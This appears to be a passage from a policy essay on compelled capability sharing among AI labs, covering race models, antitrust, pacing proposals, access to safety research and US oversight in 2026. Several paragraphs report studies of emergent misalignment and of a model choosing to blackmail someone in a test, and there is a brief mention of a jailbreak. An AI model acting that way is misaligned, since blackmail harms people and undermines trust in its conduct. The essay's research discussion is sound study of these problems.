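| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
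| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams increase the risk in every column, but information about capabilities has a mixed effect. The risk is lowest when no team knows any capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If teams already know their own capabilities, learning the others' as well makes no difference at enmity 1 but lowers the risk at enmity 0.5, because a leader who sees that nobody is close can be more careful. Forced sharing would probably add teams and tell each lab more about what the others can do.

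Both results can reverse when capability matters more. With *µ* = 4, enmity of 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams cut safety here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. If two teams also learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 4.7% to 12%, because even a strong leader cuts safety when it sees its rival is close behind.

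The model is pessimistic partly because the race happens only once. AI labs release several models a year and the lead has changed hands repeatedly, so a lab that loses one round can try again. The model also assumes that making AI safer always slows a lab down. Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* that competition can make labs more careful, because a business choosing between two equally capable models will prefer the safer one. This is convincing for harms the customer would suffer, such as leaked company files, but less so for a catastrophe that would affect everyone, whichever model they had bought. Frazier accepts that having many labs at the frontier may make losing control of an AI more likely.

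### Sharing once and sharing continuously

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about complete sharing. The paper models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Reaching the end of this period early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

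A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total risk by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For *N* competing labs it is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term contains *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the risk that it adds. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Labs that decided together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

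| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race for half the prize share | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan finds that if every lab published its capability research at once, the labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no reward for speed. Each lab's research would also advance every lab's models, so each lab would bear the full risk its work created.

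In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that start level take no precautions, because they can still win by cutting safety. Gan's result differs because nothing a lab does in that case can put it ahead. An order to release today's models would be more like the Armstrong case, because the labs would lose an advantage they already had but keep the full reward for the next one, as with the Bell patents in 1956. An order to share all future results immediately would be more like Gan's case.

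Such an order would also be the most likely to discourage research, as the earlier example of a project barely worth funding suggests. Discouraging research is how the policy would work for anyone who wants the frontier to slow down, but it would make the order a poor choice for anyone who wants both faster progress and less racing.

Real releases would come with some delay, which would restore some of the incentive to race. Under Gan's figures, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If labs had to share everything after three months, none could get much more than three months ahead. A three-month lead would raise a lab's chance of winning from 33% to about 39%, while a one-year lead would raise it to 55%. So even delayed sharing might weaken the incentive to race considerably.

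The size of these effects is very uncertain. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read what American labs published and keep their own work secret.

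*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a race between two firms in which sharing could make them race more or less. Safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern of behaviour, the leader races to a certain distance beyond what current safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower always races. If sharing brings the follower closer, the leader's pause gets shorter. But once the firms are level, both pause, provided they are not already too far beyond what safety research can handle. However, a pattern in which both firms race is also stable, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

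*Racing to Ruin (2026)* also finds that what firms know about each other matters, but in a different way from the 2013 model. It considers firms that would each stop if, and only if, their rivals stopped. When they can't easily tell whether a rival has stopped, each waits for the other to give up, so knowing that a rival has really stopped may allow a lab to stop too. An order to share models would show labs how capable their rivals are, which may encourage them to cut safety, but wouldn't necessarily show whether those rivals had stopped.

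### How people behave in a simulated race

There is little direct evidence on how people respond to being ahead or behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a simple race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

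The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In further analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. When both players had just chosen safely, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

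This fits the idea that a lead makes people more careful, but it is weak evidence. The effect of race position is barely significant, and it stops being significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. The researchers also looked for this effect only after their original predictions had failed. If the effect is real, forced sharing would give followers less reason to take risks and leaders more. There is stronger evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, which suggests that the least careful lab has a large influence on the others, whatever the gap between them.

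### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Labs could avoid much of this if they agreed to slow down together. Amanda Askell and co-authors described this in 2019 as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each lab thinks it is in its own interest to defect. But competitors who agree to produce less are usually breaking American law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. But they condemn some kinds per se, meaning without considering any justification, and these normally include agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett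 proposed in 2023. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger.

| Version of the scheme | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract with one another | High; a court might condemn it per se |
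| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with one auditor and pauses when the auditor says so | Smaller, but one lab's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement exists. Labs might reply that they were preventing a catastrophe. But as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, claiming that such bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat AI differently, but a lab's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Even if federal officials promised not to sue, state governments and private companies still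 could.

The legal risk is much smaller for other kinds of safety cooperation. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow labs to test one another's models, share accident reports and develop safety methods together. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow pauses for specific, temporary safety reasons.

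Uncertainty about antitrust law may still deter labs from legal cooperation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They have since opened an inquiry into the subject. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reported in September that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the labs wanted, but the House was about to vote on AI companies' electricity bills instead.

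This suspicion is reasonable. Patenting declined in the industries whose companies pooled their patents in the 1930s. A joint pause would slow research on purpose, and a court would have to decide whether the leading labs were pausing for safety or to protect their profits.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

Several people inside AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the U.S. government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown in September. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) reports in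 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

They all wanted others to slow down too, and Gan's model shows why. If only one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter as far as it would if all three labs kept that pace.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would require labs to assess their risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this rule to itself. Amodei does not support a general pause.

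The proposal got a cool reception outside Anthropic, as Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use regulation for its own benefit. Some supporters of regulation share this concern, including Noah (2026), who warns in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* against leaving the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

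The charge that the plan protects incumbents has some merit. A speed limit that delayed every lab equally would leave the leader in front. Testing and paperwork also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.1% of revenue at a lab that earned $20 billion and 10% at one that earned $200 million. But a waiting period that applied only to the strongest models would hold back the leaders and give followers time to catch up. Whether the plan protects incumbents therefore depends a lot on which labs and models it covers, and a rule can be good even if some companies stand to gain from it.

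The government has so far preferred voluntary measures. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium in September and said AI companies were responsible for making their products safe. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord does not limit speed, and that labs in the model would race just as hard under it.

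### Combining forced sharing with a speed limit

Forced sharing could make an agreement to slow down harder to reach because more labs would have to join it. If every lab checks on every other, going from three labs to ten raises the number of pairs from three to 45. The increase might be smaller, because sharing would add only the few companies that already have enough chips. Published methods and weights would also reach labs in other countries, and an American law could not make those labs slow down.

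Foreign labs are already close behind. A lab that waited 90 days to use a new model in its research could lose nearly all of its lead over the best Chinese open model. It probably wouldn't lose the whole 90 days, because it could keep doing research with its older models. But if the government also made it publish its methods, it would have little lead left.

Sharing could help an agreement by making it less profitable to cheat. In the earlier example, a fine of 5 would not deter a lab that expected to gain 8 by breaking the rules, but it would if sharing had cut that gain to 4. Sharing would also answer part of the complaint about incumbents, since the leader could no longer use a slowdown to protect its lead. But smaller profits alone might not slow research. After the Microsoft settlement, software companies patented more even though their profits fell.

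A government that can force labs to share would have some of the powers needed to slow them down. It could pass a law, which would remove the antitrust problem, and take labs that broke it to court. But a limit on how fast labs train models is harder to enforce than a duty to license. A company that Bell refused to license knew about the refusal and could complain to a judge. If a lab secretly trained a model faster than the law allowed, its competitors might never find out, so the government would need inspectors or some way to monitor how labs use their chips.

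Sharing could also be the penalty for breaking the speed limit. A lab that went too fast would have to give its results to the other labs covered by the law, and would lose its head start. The threat alone might be enough, as it seems to have been when IBM unbundled its software. But if the new model was dangerous, sharing would give it to more labs, so it would be safer to fine the lab and stop it from using the model.

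## Who can do safety research

The 1956 decree mostly helped newcomers, and mostly in industries where Bell sold nothing and had little reason to develop its inventions. Safety research might respond similarly if governments made AI labs share their technology.

The inference is that access lets outsiders pursue questions the lab neglects. This holds only if labs neglect some useful questions and lack of access is what keeps others from studying them. Outsiders also need funding, computing power and skill, and the models they study must be close enough to the frontier for the results to apply there. Funding is harder to find than it was for Bell's newcomers, who could sell what they invented. Most safety researchers have nothing to sell and depend on grants, universities or the labs themselves.

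Nobody has measured how forced sharing affects safety research the way economists measured its effect on patents. The available evidence shows only whether these conditions seem to hold.

### What the labs leave out

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those from six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The study searched titles and abstracts for words connected with the risks of AI in everyday use. The percentages below use its totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers, which credit each institution only for its share of each paper's authors.

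| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks. Their conclusion is fair for medicine and misinformation, but universities hardly studied persuasion either, and companies paid more attention than universities to errors, which customers notice. The gap is clearest in research on bias, which Strauss and colleagues found had come to be done almost entirely at universities.

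Open weights would not help much with research on most of these topics. To find out whether a chatbot gives patients bad advice, for example, a researcher needs records of what patients asked and what it answered, and only the company has those. Labs seem to neglect some questions, but outsiders often need a lab's records to answer them.

### What outsiders can do with weights

Someone who pays to use a closed model sends it text and gets text back. The provider may have added hidden instructions, filters or a web search, so the user can't be sure which part of the system produced the answer. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, conclude that this kind of access is enough to show that a system can do something. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, requires more access.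 Open weights are often enough for it, though some questions also require the training data or code. For example, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) examines the internal representations of 23 open models at different stages of training.

Providers also withdraw old models, which makes experiments on them impossible to repeat, whereas a downloaded model stays the same for as long as somebody keeps a copy. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, checked 74,029 papers on language research. Nearly half of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, about a third of the papers that used these companies' models relied on at least one that its provider had shut down.

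Weights also let outsiders retrain a model and watch how it changes. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) did this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, running each experiment twice with different random settings. Only two models became clearly worse both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

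Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. When misalignment appeared, the model had already learned 93% of the coding task on average, so a developer could avoid most of the problem by stopping early. This may be a little optimistic, because they counted a copy as safe if its answers were not significantly worse than those of the model trained on secure code, and that test could miss a small change.

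They also retrained OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o, which shows that a paid interface allows some experiments of this kind. But they couldn't get the intermediate copies, so they couldn't see when the misalignment began. Instead, they made the model learn more slowly, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

Other experiments require training a model from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models misbehave partly because they were trained on so much text about misbehaving AI. The team came mainly from Geodesic Research, a small independent group, with members from Cambridge, Oxford and AISI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different versions of the same text, then had them choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned option in each of 4,174 scenarios. They wrote extra training documents for only some of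 the scenarios, to test whether the effect would spread to the rest.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the advantage remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $40,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A small group can afford that. This one didn't need a leading lab's weights, but it did rely on training data and methods that other developers had published.

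### Do the results hold for stronger models?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this finding on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained copies of the model on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved or misbehaving AI, then trained the copies to reason. The documents about well-behaved AI still helped on the original scenarios, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document mostly had similar effects. When the model had to carry out tasks on its own, neither kind made a significant difference on average.

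Anthropic had more success with a related method. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for it and on stories about admirable AIs. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They also found that improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

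Anthropic and OpenAI may have got different results because Anthropic wrote its own documents, while OpenAI reused those from the outside study. The outside study had identified something worth trying, but it took people inside the two labs to find out that its fall from 45% to 9% was a poor guide to results in a stronger model.

Dong and colleagues found that the median open model in language research has 8 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a researcher who tested only models of that size might have wrongly concluded that emergent misalignment hardly ever happens. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship between size and emergent misalignment in eight open models, so size may not be the main cause.

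Other safety problems also vary in how they change with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published results and finds that larger models tend to flatter users more but are better at judging their own certainty, while results on resistance to misuse are mixed. Most of the comparisons cover only two to five model sizes.

Canale also proves that, under certain assumptions, studies of small models will underestimate how quickly the work of fixing safety problems grows as models get larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fixing one problem in a model with *N* billion parameters takes *N*^0.5 hours and fixing another takes 0.001 × *N*^1.5 hours. At 10 billion parameters, the second problem accounts for 1% of the work and a researcher could easily miss it, but at 1,000 billion it accounts for half.

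Outsiders could avoid some of this by studying larger open models, the best of which are only a few months behind the frontier, but they need the hardware to run them. DeepSeek-V3.1, the larger of the two models that became misaligned both times, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would need nine H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Dong and colleagues found that research on models with over 70 billion parameters is more concentrated in a few institutions than research on small models. Releasing more weights would not fix this concentration, because other institutions would still need the hardware.

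### Who does safety research now

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that the three main machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. It found 2,328 safety papers, whose share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full text had a link to an established safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth came from papers without such a link.

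This looks a bit like the response of Bell's newcomers. Interpretability, which usually requires access to a model's weights, was also the largest area, with 657 papers. But language models became a popular research subject after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and safety research would probably have grown quickly even if every model had been closed. The count also leaves out blog posts and unpublished papers, where a lot of safety research appears.

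The labs are still heavily involved. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, led 48 of the conference papers, slightly more than Google DeepMind's 42. Lab researchers also often work on projects that others lead. DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship in 200 safety papers, nevertheless found that the labs were rather insular and that universities were at the centre of the network. A few people with several affiliations connected the labs to the universities.

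Labs also have more influence than one would expect from the number of papers they publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities that Strauss and colleagues studied.

### The case for relying on the labs

A lab can study its best model before anyone outside sees it and change how it trains the next one. Kutasov and colleagues could apply what they learned directly to Claude's training. A university team with the same idea would have to persuade a lab to try it.

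Much of the talent is in the labs too. Asawa and Gonzalez write in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026) that many students and professors now see the labs as the only place to do the most interesting research. Both stayed in academia and want more funding for it, so they have a reason to describe the problem as serious, but the computing costs make their account believable.

If forced sharing lowered a lab's profits, safety research might suffer first. Basic science at Bell Labs eventually declined after AT&T's breakup, and an AI lab under pressure could likewise move its safety staff to product work. Strauss and colleagues cite reports that this has already begun, with research teams working more closely with product teams and companies keeping more results to themselves. No government had ordered these labs to share, so ordinary competition was enough to cause this shift, and more competition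 could make it worse.

The break-even rule gives a rough estimate of how much more research outsiders would have to do. Companies wrote 383 of the 1,178 safety papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample, or about 33%. If their safety research fell by 24%, as Bell's patenting did after 1984, universities would need to write about 12% more safety papers to make up for it. But company papers on generative AI as a whole received about 3.5 times as many citations each as university papers. If company safety papers are worth 3.5 times as much as university ones, the increase would need to be about 40%. The sample leaves out independent groups and most universities, so the labs' true share is probably smaller.

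### Depending on one employer

Safety researchers at a lab need their employer's permission to use its models and, usually, to publish. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped write the company's test of Tice and colleagues' finding.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers and accused them of a "breach of trust," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

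The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

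Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company has legitimate secrets, and some safety researchers could mishandle them. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the same company set the rules, investigated the breach and controlled the evidence. Colleagues who aren't sure what they are allowed to share may tell outside evaluators less. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

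Independent researchers have more freedom to disagree with a lab, but they may depend on a few funders. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder in 10. Still, those 120 are only about 5% of the safety papers, so the field as a whole doesn't depend on one philanthropic funder.

### Public weights, vetted access and published methods

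*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that governments should consider each part of an AI system separately, because a lab can open one part and keep another closed. Besides releasing its weights or publishing its methods, a lab can offer vetted access, which lets approved researchers or auditors use a model or read internal records that remain closed to the public and competitors.

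| Form of access | Research it permits | What it leaves out | Capability it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Interpretability, retraining and repeatable tests | Usage records, unreleased models and usually training data | A working model, to everyone |
| Vetted access | Tests of the strongest models and, if the lab agrees, study of their weights and usage records | Anything the lab excludes, and anyone it turns down | Little, unless something leaks |
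| Published methods | Experiments on how training affects behaviour | The lab's own model | Know-how, mainly to those with enough chips |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a lab can't take back weights once they are public, and people can misuse them. Existing open models may be good enough for much interpretability research, so an order to release the newest models' weights would add little unless those models behave differently. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the newest models, and vetted access would let researchers study it without giving the models to everyone.

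Vetted access can take several forms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests letting approved researchers either download the weights or work with the model in a protected environment without seeing the weights directly. Downloading allows more kinds of experiment, but downloaded weights are easier to leak. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples of usage records and giving accredited auditors more, under confidentiality agreements. This would help with the questions about medicine and misinformation that researchers can't answer from the weights.

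Outside evaluators with deep access have already found gaps in one lab's internal monitoring. But Asawa and Gonzalez object that labs still choose who gets access, what they can study and how much they can publish. A lab could turn down the people most likely to embarrass it. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, though it would still need the lab's cooperation.

Even an independent body would probably favour researchers with a track record, which could exclude the kind of newcomer who gained most from the Bell decree. The transistor symposium of 1952 was closer to vetted access, yet most of the extra citations came from companies that had not attended. A vetted programme will miss some good researchers who cannot be identified in advance.

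Those people can use published methods if they have enough computing power. Commenters on *How much of AI labs' research is safety* say that labs publish a good deal of safety work but rarely publish methods that make their best models more capable. If they're right, an order to publish everything would mostly release capability methods. A narrower order could cover safety tests, failed safety experiments and the data behind them. Publishing results like OpenAI's disappointing one with Tice and colleagues' documents could keep other researchers from relying on a method that may not work in stronger models.

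## Oversight of a few labs or of many

An outside researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model usually can't make the lab fix it. A government might be able to, but forced sharing would change how many companies it has to supervise and how much power it has over each.

### Easy to inspect or hard to do without

A few labs are easier to inspect than many. Suppose, for illustration, that a government employs 30 people who understand how labs train frontier models. It can assign ten to each of three labs, but only two to each of fifteen. A lab that keeps its weights private can also withdraw or correct a model for every user at once. In June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an order about its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company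 announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers.

On the other hand, a threat to shut down a lab works only if the government can manage without that lab. If a single company supplied AI to the armed forces, the tax office and the hospitals, closing it would hurt the government as much as the company. Officials would also have to ask the company's engineers what was safe, since hardly anyone else would know. Relying on the company in this way can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to oversee.

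Going from one lab to three gives the government alternatives and adds only two companies to inspect. Another twelve labs would mean twelve more inspections, and would probably make the government only slightly less dependent on each lab. Oversight may therefore work best with a handful of labs. Nobody has tested this, but the 1956 Bell settlement is a well-documented example of what can go wrong with only one company.

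### How Bell kept Western Electric

The 1949 lawsuit sought to split up a company that the armed forces relied on. Bell Labs had helped develop the Allies' radar and worked on about a thousand other wartime projects, and it later ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Greene (1983) recounts the settlement in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, his review of the later breakup agreement, relying mostly on the House subcommittee's 1959 report.

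In February 1952 the president of Bell Labs asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the case suspended until the Korean War ended. Lovett wrote to the Attorney General in March. The subcommittee found that nobody in the Defense Department had independently checked whether a trial would slow military work. Greene says the Attorney General refused, while Watzinger and colleagues say Bell got its suspension. Either way, the court record shows no activity between late 1951 and April 1953.

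The new Eisenhower administration was more sympathetic. In June 1953 Attorney General Brownell told AT&T's general counsel, T.B. Price, that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case" and suggested that AT&T could find concessions that would do it "no real injury". Both remarks come from Price's memorandum, dated about eight months later. He may have remembered the meeting in a way that suited AT&T, but later events fit his account.

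That summer the Defense Department asked AT&T to explain why the department should want the case to end. AT&T wrote its answer to look like the department's own work. Charles Wilson, the new Defense Secretary, then signed an almost identical letter to Brownell, arguing that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

In December 1955 the Justice Department agreed to a decree similar to AT&T's 1954 proposal. But the government got somewhat more than AT&T had offered, since the proposal had included a reasonable fee even for existing patents.

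The court gave the agreement little scrutiny. The transcript of the hearing is six pages long, and the judge asked only one substantive question, which was whether licensees would get a general explanation of Bell's know-how as well as its drawings. The government's lawyers said yes. AT&T's lawyers apparently disagreed but said nothing, so the judge may have approved the decree believing it required more sharing than it did.

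In its 1959 report, the subcommittee accused Brownell of "partiality toward the defendants". Its investigators had to piece the story together from other files because the Justice Department refused to hand over its own. The Defense Department cooperated, but it gave AT&T the same documents a day after the company asked for them.

Stanley Barnes, the antitrust chief, defended the settlement. He thought confining Bell to a regulated business was enough to keep it from charging excessive prices and excluding other suppliers. He was wrong about the suppliers. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, partly because it had concluded that the 1956 decree did not protect competition in telephone equipment.

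The military's concern had some basis, but there were other ways to address it. The 1982 agreement left Western Electric and Bell Labs together and required the new regional telephone companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security. Independent analysts in 1953 might have found a similar compromise.

Congress later passed the Tunney Act to try to prevent settlements like the one in 1956. The act introduced the present rules on public comment and made judges review decrees more seriously. Greene received more than 600 comments on the 1982 agreement. He noted that AT&T and the Defense Department had again worked together improperly during that case.

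### The orders of June 2026

In the 1950s, defence officials cited national security to protect AT&T from the Justice Department. Today the American government cites it both to work more closely with AI labs and to restrain them. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements to use the technology of eight AI companies on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes this as putting AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters". But the department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Having several suppliers presumably made it easier to act against one of them, whereas the Eisenhower administration had no alternative to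 Bell Labs.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting labs to let the government test their most advanced models before release. Participation is voluntary, and nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The export restriction in effect barred everyone from using the models, presumably because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality right away.

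The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials have often used such letters to control chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never this broadly.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company said that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the letter gave no details. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised the concerns. The government published neither the order nor its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether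 it had overreacted.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. Before lifting them on 30 June, the government let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, which suggests it already saw a disadvantage in doing without the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, GovConWire reports. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and got permission for a wider release in July.

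The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law behind it. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, thinks OpenAI agreed to the delay because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, since IBM also changed its prices under threat of a lawsuit, without a court order. But the argument rests mainly on how the government treated two labs over about a month, which does not establish that every later model needed approval.

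The Center for American Progress also worries about political abuse. A president who controls access to new models could, for example, let one party's campaign use them before the other's. This danger, too, is greater when only a few labs exist, because a government can pressure three companies more easily than fifty.

Few of the critics object to the power itself. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. The administration reportedly finished its framework for testing models in August but did not publish it. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group ARI and its allies ask the White House to publish it. These proposals resemble the Tunney Act, which also relied on publication and an independent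 judge.

### Audits in Washington and fines in Brussels

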